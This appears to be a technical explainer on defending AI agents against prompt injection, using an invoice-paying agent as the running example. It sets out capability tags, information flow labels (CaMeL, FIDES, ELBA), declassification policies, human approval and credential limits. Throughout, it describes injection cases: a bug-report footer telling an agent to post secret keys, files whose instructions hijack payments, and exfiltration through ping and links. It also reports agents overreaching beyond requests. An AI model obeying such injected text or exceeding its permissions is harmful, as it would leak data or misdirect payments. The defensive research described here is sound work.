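AG(pay → delivery_checked)
AG(problem_found → AF(message_sent))
```

AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "eventually, on every path". The agent may therefore pay only after checking delivery, and every problem it finds must lead to a message.

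CaMeLoT could fully reproduce the integrity checks in 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo. Most of the other six depend on facts available only at run time, such as who can open a shared file. The two systems agreed on 59 of the 75 programs that did what the user wanted; the comparison left out the 22 that didn't.

The researchers then wrote seven unsafe programs for an agent that responds to security alerts. One disconnected a computer before anyone had approved it. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had designed the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows what CaMeLoT adds but not how often real programs break such rules. In a further test, users asked for shortcuts, such as skipping approval because a colleague had already raised the alarm by phone. CaMeLoT rejected all four resulting programs, which CaMeL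 allowed.

CaMeLoT doesn't evaluate the conditions in a program. It can confirm that the delivery check comes before the payment, but not that the program pays only if the check passes. It also can't compare an account number with the register, because it has no access to the number. It can only reject every account number from a PDF or leave the comparison to CaMeL, so it doesn't replace run-time checks.

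### Instructions inside the document

Requests such as "do what this letter asks" remain a problem for CaMeL, since its planner can't read the letter. One AgentDojo banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. In Garby and colleagues' reruns without policies, the planner wrote a loop that translated each instruction in the file into the matching tool call. The program never changed, but whoever wrote the file could choose the actions, and the attack succeeded in two runs.

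Policies can block such a loop, but they also block honest requests to pay a bill by following the instructions in it. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose planner can mark, before reading anything, where the program may use an untrusted value. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice the rate of CaMeL with policies. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's threat model excludes this kind of attack because the user has in effect asked the agent to trust the document.

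### Clicks, images and sound

Tags don't make clicks easier to check. A call such as `click(412, 630)` contains two numbers that a vision model read from a screenshot, which the interpreter can correctly tag as untrusted. But a policy that rejects untrusted coordinates would block every click, and one that accepts them would treat a button that sends £4,800 the same as one that closes a window.

None of these tests of CaMeL's tags and policies used images or audio. Dongol's proofs treat an untrusted input as an abstract value. Foerster and colleagues tested the separation of planner and reader on screenshots, but that doesn't show how well payment policies work with screenshots.

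The tags should carry over, because the interpreter derives them from the file that the quarantined model received, whether it is a PDF or a voicemail. Reading errors are a separate problem. If the model gets one digit of an account number wrong, the number will almost certainly fail to match the register and the payment will wait for the clerk, but if it transcribes £4,300 as £4,800, the payment can go through.

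## Information flow control

CaMeL's planner must write its whole program before the agent reads the mailbox. Most agents instead read each result before choosing the next action. Information flow control allows this by labelling the planner's context. The software updates the label whenever new material enters the context and checks it before each action.

The main example is FIDES, a planner that Microsoft researchers published in 2025. The Agent Framework feature described earlier is based on its design.

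### A running label on the context

At the start of a run, the context contains only the developer's instructions and the user's request, so its label is normally trusted and public. Each new message can make the label more restrictive:

new context label = old context label ⊔ label of the message

When the model requests a tool call, the request gets the context's label, because anything in the context could have influenced it. The tool's result gets the join of the labels of the request, its arguments and any data the tool read.

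Information flow control rules can stop an injected action even if the model follows the injected instructions. Once a stranger's email is in the context, every later request counts as untrusted, and the software can refuse to make payments. This has a serious drawback, because a single email then prevents the agent from paying anyone for the rest of the run.

### How FIDES hides untrusted results

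FIDES keeps most untrusted material out of the context, so the label doesn't change:

1. When a tool returns a result, the software compares the label of each field with the label of the context. The planner sees a field only if adding it would leave the context's label unchanged. Otherwise, the software stores the value in a variable and shows the planner a name such as `#read_emails_0.body`.
2. The planner can use a variable as an argument without seeing its contents. The software inserts the value just before the call and keeps the value's own label, so a trusted request can carry an untrusted argument.
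3. The planner can ask a quarantined model a question about a variable and specify the type of answer. The answer goes into a new variable, labelled with the join of the context and the variables that the model read.
4. The planner can inspect a variable. Its contents then enter the context, and the context takes on the variable's label.
5. The software checks a policy before every tool call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The planner queries the quarantined model for a yes or no and inspects the answer. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the meeting details, then passes them to the calendar tool without inspecting them.

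Strictly, even a yes/no answer drawn from untrusted content is untrusted and should make the context untrusted. FIDES therefore records an answer's type next to its label and ranks types by how much information they can carry, from yes/no through a choice from a fixed list to free text. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes/no answer while rejecting untrusted text. If the answer decides only whether to schedule a meeting, a malicious email could cause an unwanted meeting but couldn't make the agent take a different action.

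### Two policies and their looser versions

FIDES has two basic policies. The integrity policy allows a consequential action only if the request and all its arguments are trusted. The confidentiality policy lets a tool send information only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Alone, it doesn't prevent injections, but it limits the damage, since a hijacked agent can send data only to people who are already allowed to see it.

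The AgentDojo tests of FIDES used two looser rules, and both would be risky for the invoice agent. For payments, the software checked only whether the request was trusted and ignored the labels of the arguments. A planner could therefore pass an account number from the PDF, still hidden in a variable, straight to the payment tool. The company would also need a rule that account numbers come from the register.

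A call to send an email could go ahead even if it failed the confidentiality check, provided the context was trusted. The reasoning is that a trusted request to share something is probably intentional, as when a user asks the agent to send a file to an outsider. But the rule wouldn't stop a letter to supplier A if the quarantined model had copied supplier B's prices into it.

### What can still leak

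The researchers prove that label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take two versions of the company's data, d₁ and d₂, that differ only in private information, and suppose the agent performs the same sequence of operations g on both. Everything public must then come out the same:

if d₁ and d₂ agree on all public data, so do g(d₁) and g(d₂)

The condition covers what the agent writes but not how it chooses its actions. Suppose the clerk tells the agent to ask supplier A for a discount if supplier B charges less. Even if the request doesn't mention B, A could learn something about B's prices from receiving it. The guarantee also doesn't cover the timing of messages or the size of network packets.

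A stronger property, noninterference, would cover such choices. The researchers considered it too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid the agent from writing anything public after reading anything private.

Hidden data can also influence the planner's choices. In one example, a user asks the agent to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. FIDES hides the channel names and the messages, but the planner can still count the variables and pick the emptiest channel. Anyone who can post in those channels could change which one Alice joins. A stranger who sends the invoice agent 20 attachments has a similar influence, even if the planner never reads them.

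### FIDES on AgentDojo

The researchers used one attack wording and assumed that the attacker knew the agent's tools. They labelled a field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. The labels therefore fitted the attacks perfectly, but a company has to choose labels without knowing where an attack will come from.

With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against a basic planner, 21 against FIDES without policies and none against FIDES with policies. AgentDojo's scripts counted three successes against FIDES with policies, but the researchers inspected them and found no real injections. For example, one script counts a tool call as a success even if the policy blocked it. The count also excludes attacks that only change the wording of an answer, which FIDES isn't designed to stop.

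The 21 successes show that hiding content in variables isn't enough on its own when the planner can inspect them. The planner can read a hostile email and then follow its instructions unless a policy prevents this.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking. The averages give each environment equal weight.

| Model and planner | Policies | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
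|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic | Off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o, basic | On | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | Off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | On | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| o1, basic | Off | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
| o1, basic | On | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| o1, FIDES | Off | 77.5 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 77.6 |
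| o1, FIDES | On | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

In the paper's headline comparisons, which apply the policies to both planners, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1. Compared with an unprotected agent, FIDES with policies completed 34 points fewer with GPT-4o and 23 points fewer with o1.

With policies off, FIDES's task completion rate was about 24 points lower than the basic planner's with GPT-4o, but only 6 points lower with o1. GPT-4o confused variable names and often failed to use the quarantined model when it should have. Both models are old, and current ones would probably lose less.

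Better models won't eliminate the remaining loss in task completion. The researchers judged that the choice of tools depends on the data in 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, such as those that involve reading a file and following its instructions. They also left typed answers out of these tests, so FIDES had no safe way to reveal a yes or no to the planner. It could therefore be expected to complete at most about 56% of the banking tasks and 57% of the Slack tasks, and with o1 it had nearly reached both limits. The limits are approximate because a planner can sometimes complete a data-dependent task by guessing or by correctly doing nothing.

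A better planner could improve results more in the office and travel environments, where the ceilings are 95% and 90%. The clerk's request to pay for delivered goods also suits FIDES fairly well, because it fixes most of the actions in advance and the agent can check deliveries in the company's own records.

### The GitHub bug report

Microsoft's May 2026 experimental release shows how the labels would stop an attack on the bug-sorting agent described earlier. The agent can read reports, read and write files in the repository, and post comments.

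An attacker submits what looks like an ordinary report about a failed build on a Mac. In a footer, the attacker asks the agent to read `.env`, a settings file that often contains passwords and keys, and post its contents as a public comment. Microsoft turned hiding off for this example, so the main model reads the footer and may obey it.

| What the agent does | Label of the result | Context label afterwards |
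|---|---|---|
| Reads the bug report | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
| Reads `.env` | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private |
| Tries to post the contents | None, because the software blocks the call | Untrusted, private |

The comment tool accepts only public context, so the software blocks the comment and asks a person for approval. If the footer had instead contained an instruction to overwrite a file, the file-writing tool would have rejected the call because the context was untrusted.

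According to Microsoft's introduction, untrusted content is enough to block a comment, but the sample code gives the comment tool only a confidentiality limit. An injected comment that contains nothing private, such as a link to a malicious download, might therefore get through. This part of the example should be checked before anyone copies it.

Hiding is on by default, but Microsoft's documentation describes and demonstrates it only for text, not images or audio. The documentation also describes hiding as applying to tool results, whereas a screenshot that the clerk pastes into the chat arrives in the user's message, so the company shouldn't assume the software will hide it.

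The documentation gives a stricter default for unlabelled tools than the May announcement did, treating their output as untrusted but still public. If a developer forgot to label the voicemail tool, this default would block payments but might still let the agent email the caller's words to anyone. A company should test which default its version uses.

### Label creep

Labels tend to become more restrictive over a long agent run, which engineers call label creep. For example, one untrusted attachment can block all later payments. In the AgentDojo tests, label creep sharply reduced the basic planner's completion rate on Slack tasks but barely affected travel tasks, because many travel tools could run in an untrusted context as long as nothing confidential leaked.

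A single unnecessary lookup can make an agent's context untrusted. In one Slack task, this happened when the planner requested a list of all channels, even though the user had named the channel.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an extreme case, label explosion, in which every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. This can happen because software can't tell which of a model's inputs affected a given output.

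Agent Framework has a dry-run mode that tracks labels without blocking anything, so a company can see which calls a policy would have stopped before deciding how to handle them. Microsoft recommends using the audit log for this.

FIDES addresses this by hiding the documents from the planner. This keeps the guarantee, but the planner has to work from short answers to questions about them, and each question adds a model call.

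### Separate labels for remembered items

Another remedy is to label individual items instead of a whole session, which *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes for an agent's long-term memory. Suppose a session contains a user preference (trusted and public), a private email (trusted and secret) and an extract from a web page (untrusted and public). A single label for the session would be untrusted and secret, and everything the agent remembered from it would carry that label, including the preference.

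AgentKernel instead splits the conversation into segments by source and extracts the items worth remembering. For each item, it identifies which segments support it and looks for the least restrictive label that still covers enough of that support. The preference can then stay trusted and public.

This gives up some certainty. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write text that blurs the boundary between two sources, causing an item to be labeled too permissively. They accept this risk because other parts of their system separately limit what tools can do. They present a design and a security argument, but no experiments measuring how often the labels would be wrong.

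A source can also influence a stored item without supporting it. For example, a web page might cause the model to remember one of the user's statements but leave out the sentence that qualified it. Labelling stored items doesn't help during the current session, because the model has already read everything together.

### Sub-agents with their own labels

An agent can also delegate the reading to a sub-agent whose label is separate from its own. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents ELBA, a system in which agents act by writing Haskell programs. Before a program runs, Haskell's type checker rejects it if it uses any operation outside the permitted set. While the program runs, an existing library, LIO, tracks the labels.

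The main agent can start a sub-agent in a separate compartment. The sub-agent's label becomes more restrictive as it reads, but the main agent's label doesn't change, because the result comes back sealed. Unlike a quarantined model, the sub-agent keeps its tools, and the software checks each call against the sub-agent's label. A sub-agent that reads a supplier's complaint could look up the order itself. If the complaint hijacked the sub-agent, the software would still block a payment it tried to make.

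The researchers tested ELBA on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. All four resisted all 105 ordinary attacks even without policies, so the researchers simulated a worst case in which the attacker's text replaced the entire prompt of any sub-agent that received an injection.

With policies on, none of the 735 forced attacks on each model succeeded, compared with 16% to 42% with policies off, depending on the model. The policies also reduced the share of user tasks completed during these attacks from 67–76% to 40–48%. In a separate comparison with policies on, ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL.

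ELBA's security doesn't depend on the model, so its result is stronger than zero successes for attacks that the models resist anyway. But label creep affects sub-agents too. Once a sub-agent has read a stranger's file, it can't take actions that the policy allows only in trusted contexts, and the main agent can't read the sub-agent's sealed report without taking on the same label.

### Graded labels

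A label could also record how much an input influenced the result. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests several ways to estimate this, such as removing an input and measuring how the agent's likely actions change. If removing a voicemail made no difference to a payment request, the software could leave the voicemail's label off that request.

This could reduce label creep considerably, but nobody has yet worked out how to track labels precisely through a language model. A graded label would also replace a definite rule with an estimate, and an attacker could look for cases where the estimate is wrong. Even a small influence can do a lot of damage if it decides whether a payment goes ahead.

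Some systems already use a model to assign labels. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to label risky requests in multi-agent systems, then applies fixed rules to block dangerous combinations, such as reading a password and sending it outside. The average attack success rate fell from 69.3% to 12.7% on four benchmarks, but rose to 32.3% when the researchers disguised the requests with the most effective of four jailbreak methods. Many of these attacks were harmful requests rather than injections, so the figures aren't comparable with those for FIDES. They do show that fixed rules can't make up for a model's labeling mistakes.

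### Errors at the edge of the tracked system

Garby and colleagues warn that flow tracking protects only the parts of a system it reaches, and that mistakes are easy to make at the boundary. In one of their examples, the CaMeL retry loop described earlier, the interpreter tracked labels but the ordinary Python code that ran the retries didn't.

By design, FIDES doesn't track secrets through the agent's choices, and it allows a policy to accept short typed answers. Garby and colleagues consider both decisions defensible, but they are concerned that someone reviewing a run can't tell whether an accepted "yes" was a harmless exception or a leak.

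The LLMbda calculus is a proposed small programming language for agents in which every value and the conversation with the model have labels. A programmer has to write any exception to the integrity rules explicitly. In one example, a program tells the model that x is false, sends a correction only if a secret is true, and then asks for x. The interpreter stops the program before the correction, because sending it would make a public conversation depend on the secret.

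Using the proof checker Lean, Garby and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language. Secrets can't affect public results except through whether the program finishes. Because language models are random, the theorem compares probabilities. Let Δ be the distance between the public results for two different secrets, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), and let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that the program doesn't finish. Then:

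Δ ≤ (p₁ + p₂) / 2

If the program fails to finish 10% of the time with one secret and 20% with the other, the distance is at most 0.15. A run that a policy stops counts as unfinished, so the guarantee is weaker for a program that policies often stop. An attacker who can trigger many runs and see which ones fail may learn more from each run.

For the invoice agent, the boundary includes any code that retries failed runs, the error messages that suppliers can see, and the window in which the clerk approves exceptions. The company should either apply the label rules to these or limit what they can reveal, for instance by not retrying a blocked run automatically.

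### Capabilities and running labels

Capabilities and information flow control use similar labels, but CaMeL tags the values in a program, while FIDES also labels the planner's context. CaMeL's planner writes the whole program before it has any data, so it suits tasks whose steps are clear from the request, including loops over many files. FIDES chooses each step after seeing the previous result, so it can also handle tasks in which the next step depends on trusted data, such as an unexpected entry in the register, or on a short answer that the policy accepts. It can read a stranger's letter in full if it doesn't need to take a consequential action afterwards. With strict policies, neither system lets a stranger's letter determine who gets paid.

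### The invoice agent's label after each step

The invoice agent can use the four trust tiers instead of FIDES's two integrity labels. The company should start the context in the record tier. If the context started in the instruction tier, the software would hide every register entry from the planner, because register entries have a more restrictive label. The policy allows payments only while the context is in the record tier or better. The account number must come from the register, but the amount can come from a known sender, up to a limit.

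| Step | Label of the new data | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk types the request | Instruction; staff | Record; staff |
| The agent fetches the email and PDF, which the software hides | Known-sender; staff and supplier | Record; staff |
| The agent fetches the voicemail and screenshot, which the software hides | Stranger; staff | Record; staff |
| The agent reads the supplier's register entry | Record; staff | Record; staff |
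| The agent checks the delivery in the warehouse records | Record; staff | Record; staff |
| The quarantined model extracts the total, which stays hidden | Known-sender; staff | Record; staff |
| The agent pays the supplier, and the software allows it | Payment receipt: known-sender; staff (hidden) | Record; staff |
| The agent inspects the voicemail transcript | Stranger; staff | Stranger; staff |
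| The agent requests another payment, and the software refuses | None | Stranger; staff |

The agent should therefore finish its payments before it inspects the voicemail, or leave the voicemail to the clerk.

Writing to a supplier about a problem is harder. The context contains material that only staff may read, so anything the agent drafts gets the same restriction, even a letter based entirely on the supplier's own invoice. A strict confidentiality policy would block every such letter. The looser AgentDojo version would allow them, even if one contained another supplier's prices. The company could start a separate run for each letter, with only that supplier's invoice and a request that contains nothing private. Staff and that supplier would then both be allowed to read the draft, so the strict policy would let the agent send it.

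## Deciding what each tier may trigger and when to promote an input

The label on the invoice agent's context shows whether a stranger could have influenced that context. The company still has to decide which tool calls to allow in each case. It can record its decisions in a table with three entries for each tool: the lowest tier from which the tool accepts requests, the most private data a call to it may include, and whether the software blocks a call that breaks either limit or asks a person whether to allow it.

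The company also needs a safe way to make exceptions. When a supplier really changes banks, the new account number arrives in an outside document, and the agent can't use it until someone promotes it to the record tier. Fraudsters will try to get their own account numbers promoted the same way.

### First drafts from tool annotations

The simplest policy uses only two labels. Willison (2025) describes Tim Kellogg's proposal to mark a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can take a critical action, and to keep the agent from using both kinds together. The invoice agent has to read the mailbox (red) and make payments (blue), so it needs finer rules.

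Tools that use the Model Context Protocol can come with four hints about their behaviour:

| Hint | What it means if true | Value if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things, as well as add them | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | True |

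Microsoft suggests turning these into first-draft policies. The software can always allow read-only tools that stay inside the company's systems. It can allow read-only tools that reach outside, such as web search, only if all their arguments are public, because a search query can carry a secret out. Destructive tools may always need a person's review.

These three rules don't cover the invoice agent's most important tools. A payment isn't read-only, but a developer could honestly mark it as non-destructive, because it adds a transaction and deletes nothing. The same is true of sending an email. The company should add a fourth rule requiring a record-tier context for any tool that changes something outside the company, at least until someone writes a more specific policy.

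Hints are also only as reliable as the server that supplies them, as the Model Context Protocol maintainers warn. Having a model classify the tools isn't a safe substitute. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 sort tools by their descriptions and simulated rules that banned whole categories. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped. The invoice agent has fewer than a dozen tools, so a person can check every row.

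### The Teams message policy

Microsoft has published a complete policy for a tool that posts messages to a channel in Teams, its workplace chat program. The policy first collects the integrity label of the agent's context, the list of people who may read the message, and the channel's current members, which it looks up in Teams. It then works out who would see the message without permission:

missing = channel members − permitted readers

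The policy applies the first of these clauses that fits:

1. Allow the message if the context is trusted.
2. Allow it if nobody is missing.
3. Ask a person, and list the users who would gain access.
4. Deny it.

Suppose the agent is about to post a comparison of two suppliers' prices, which only the clerk and the manager may read, in a channel that includes a contractor. If the context is trusted, the software posts the message. If the agent has read the voicemail, the context is untrusted, and the software asks for approval before posting because the contractor isn't one of the permitted readers.

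In the published code, the condition for asking is that the number of missing people is zero or more, which is always true. The policy can therefore reach the last clause only if it can't work out the number, for example because the Teams lookup failed, and it never denies a message because of its labels.

### Robust declassification

Declassification is the deliberate release of data to people who couldn't previously read it. Microsoft's policy is meant to make declassification robust, so that a prompt injection can't trigger it. The idea comes from earlier programming-language research. In *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic define robustness more broadly as preventing an attacker from affecting whether the system releases information or which information it releases. An attacker who interferes with the system therefore learns no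 more than one who only observes it.

Their example is a one-line program, in which `z` is secret and `y` is public:

```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

An attacker who can change `x` controls whether a release happens, and one who can change `z`, for instance by copying another secret into it, controls what is released. For the invoice agent, `x` might be the decision to write to a supplier and `z` the text of the letter.

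The Teams policy protects the decision to send a message more than it protects the message's text. Its first clause checks the label of the context but not the integrity of the message, so it has the same gap as the looser email rule in the FIDES tests.

The third clause lets a hijacked agent ask for a release, so the protection depends on the person's answer. The second clause protects only secrecy, so a hijacked agent could still post a false notice about new bank details in the accounts channel, where everyone is allowed to read it.

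A stricter version for the invoice agent would check the readers first. If someone is missing, the software would ask only when both the context and the message are in the record tier or better. Otherwise it would deny the call. This would also catch the model's own mistakes, which the published policy allows in a trusted context.

### Grounds for promotion

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* ties each promotion to a defined purpose. The company should therefore promote one value for one use, as Yocam and colleagues did with an invoice number, and leave the rest of the file in its tier. Four kinds of evidence can justify this, and they establish different things:

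| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The value matches an independent record | The company already held the same value | Whether a new value is genuine |
| The value has a narrow type, such as yes or no | The value can influence the agent in only a few ways | Whether it is true |
| A person has checked the original page or recording | The value is what the page shows or the speaker says | Who made the file, and whether it is true |
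| The supplier has confirmed it through a second channel | Someone at a contact the company already knew agrees | Whether an attacker controls that contact too |

A value's match with a record is evidence only if the value came from a source other than that record. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) illustrates this with a sealed-bid auction. Bob can't read Alice's bid, but he can submit "Alice's bid plus one" and let the system calculate it. If the auctioneer accepts the result as Bob's own bid, Bob always wins. The paper's remedy, transparent endorsement, forbids promoting a value that contains information its supplier couldn't have seen.

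The invoice agent could make a similar mistake. If the quarantined model has the register entry in its prompt when it reads the account number from the PDF, it may return the register's number instead. The comparison then succeeds whatever number the PDF contains, and the clerk gets no warning that someone altered the invoice. The quarantined model's prompt should therefore never include anything from the register. For the same reason, a clerk who phones a supplier should ask for the new account number, not read it out and ask whether it is correct.

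### What the approver sees

A human check can fail if the person sees something different from what the machine read. With a PDF like Liu and Ming's, a clerk could see the right account number on the page and approve the payment, and the software would then send the money to a different account number in the extracted text. Checking a summary is no safer, because the model that wrote it may have followed the hidden text.

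The approval prompt should therefore show the exact account number and amount that the software will send. Next to each value, it should show the part of the page, or play the part of the recording, that the value supposedly came from. If any value changes after approval, the software should ask again.

Even exact values may not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor "summary totals only". Injected text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

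They tested four approval prompts on 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instructions and a log of events as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
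| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last prompt showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the auditor would receive it. Organising the facts this way reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, after adjustment, but the benefit is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Most of the improvement came from showing more information.

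Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, whereas a clerk may see one attack a year and will probably be less alert. A prompt can show only what the software has detected. In a separate test, the monitor that traces where files came from detected 89.2% of the violations.

Few products show people this kind of information. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 production agents in April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while running, but none offered users trust labels. Microsoft's experimental dialogs can highlight where untrusted data came from and who would gain access to private data.

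### Approval fatigue

People also stop reading prompts when they see too many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, a research company replaced one routine prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

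Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic reported this comparison while explaining why it had made the classifier the default, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. The comparison also doesn't show how well the classifier blocks tailored attacks, and wunderwuzzi later found one that usually got past it. But the testers' results fit other evidence that people approve commands carelessly.

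*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved some of its actions without a close look. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) blamed time pressure, fatigue and too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompts showed commands without their effects on files.

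Letting users set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In Yan's main experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent sometimes did more than they had asked, such as reading their bank transactions. One group approved every action individually. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and picked "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules.

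When the software then requested approval for the excessive actions, the people who had written rules approved 67%, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually. Choosing "ask" may have already made the rule writers feel protected, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason. The agent proposed the excessive actions without being attacked, so these rates may not apply to fraud.

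These results affect how the company should fill in the last column of its table. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying the rules that deny actions first, then the rules that allow them, and sending everything else to a person. For an agent that handles 40 invoices a day, that could easily be too much to review. The software should send a decision to a person only when that person can get information the software can't. A clerk can call the colleague who placed an order about an unusually large invoice. But if an account number doesn't match the register and the clerk has only the invoice to consult, the software should block the payment.

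### Limits that hold when labels fail

Sooner or later someone will mislabel a tool or approve the wrong request, so the company needs limits that don't depend on labels. The most useful is a narrow payment credential that pays only accounts in the register, has a daily limit and expires when the run ends. The payment service can issue it. The software that reads attachments needs no payment credential, and the agent needs no credential to edit the register. A completely hijacked planner could then overpay a real supplier or pay one too early, but couldn't send money to a new account.

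Outbound connections need limits too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which text hidden in a code file led Claude Code to read secret keys and send them out with `ping`, a command for testing network connections. Claude Code asked for approval for many commands that could send data, but its developers had listed `ping` as harmless. Blocking unknown destinations at the network level, including in lookups that translate site names into addresses, would have been safer than judging commands by name.

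A web address can also carry data. If an agent opens an attacker's link with a secret added to the end, the secret appears in the attacker's server logs, even if the agent was only loading an image. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of trusted sites isn't enough because many trusted sites forward visitors to other addresses. Instead, ChatGPT opens a link automatically only if an independent web crawler has already seen that exact address. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address it has found is unlikely to contain their secrets. For other links, ChatGPT tries a different site or shows the user a warning.

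This safeguard doesn't make the page trustworthy. A hijacked agent could also leak a little information through which public pages it chooses to open.

Companies can also turn off risky tools. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a setting that does this for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. The setting limits browsing to stored copies of pages and disables agent mode, deep research and file downloads. Willison (2026) welcomed it because it blocks the route by which stolen data would leave.

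According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page, users can still upload files with the setting on, and an instruction hidden in a file can still distort an answer. The setting also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In company workspaces, administrators decide which connected apps remain available. OpenAI advises them not to enable actions that change anything unless they can confirm that an attacker wouldn't see the result.

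The invoice agent can't give up such actions, because its job is to pay outsiders and write to them. OpenAI's test also exposes an easily overlooked channel, the short reference that usually goes with a bank transfer. The recipient can read it, so a hijacked agent could use it to send one supplier another's prices. The software should fill in the reference itself, using only the invoice number.

### The invoice agent's table

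The company can now complete its table. The second column gives the least trusted tier the context may be in when the agent makes the request.

| Tool | Lowest tier | Limits on the arguments | Most private data it may carry | If a call breaks a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the register or warehouse records | Stranger | None | Staff only | Block |
| Fetch mail | Stranger | Accounts mailbox only | Staff only | Block |
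| Report to the clerk | Stranger | The software adds the source of each item | Staff only | Block |
| Put a payment on hold | Stranger | Can delay a payment but not cancel it | Staff only | Block |
| Pay a supplier | Record | Account from the register; amount from a known sender or better, up to the supplier's limit; reference filled in by the software | Staff only to the bank; the supplier sees just the amount and invoice number | Ask if only the amount is over the limit; otherwise block |
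| Write to a supplier | Known-sender, in a separate run for each supplier | Address from the register | Data that staff and that supplier may read | Ask if the context and text are both in the record tier or better; otherwise block |
| Open a web page | Record | None | Public | Block |
| Change bank details | None | The agent has no credential for this | None | Block |

The row for web pages effectively turns that tool off, because the agent's context always contains data that only staff may read. The agent can report to the clerk after reading anything, so a stranger's claims can still reach a person. The software adds the source to each report so that the clerk doesn't mistake such a claim for the agent's own finding.

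### A genuine change of bank details

Suppose the voicemail was genuine and the supplier has changed banks. The email passes the domain checks, and the PDF shows the new account number.

1. **Arrival.** The software puts the email and PDF in the known-sender tier and the voicemail in the stranger tier. A quarantined model reads the account number from the PDF without seeing the register.
2. **Mismatch.** The software compares that number with the register and finds a difference. Paying the new account would break the table's rules, and the old account may be closed, so the software puts the payment on hold.
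3. **Report.** The clerk sees both numbers, the part of the PDF that shows the new one, and a button that plays the voicemail. The report has no button to approve the payment.
4. **Second channel.** The clerk calls a phone number that staff entered in the register before the email arrived. They don't use a number from the email, the voicemail or any field that the supplier can edit online. The clerk asks the supplier to read out the new account number and types it in.
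5. **Promotion.** The software checks that the typed number matches the one in the PDF. A second employee reviews the evidence and changes the register, using a credential that the agent doesn't have. The company records the old and new numbers, the evidence, both employees' names and the time. Only the account number enters the record tier, while the PDF and voicemail stay where they were.
6. **Payment.** The agent starts a new run with an empty context and a new payment credential, and requests a payment to the account now in the register. The total is under the supplier's limit, so the software makes the payment without asking anyone.

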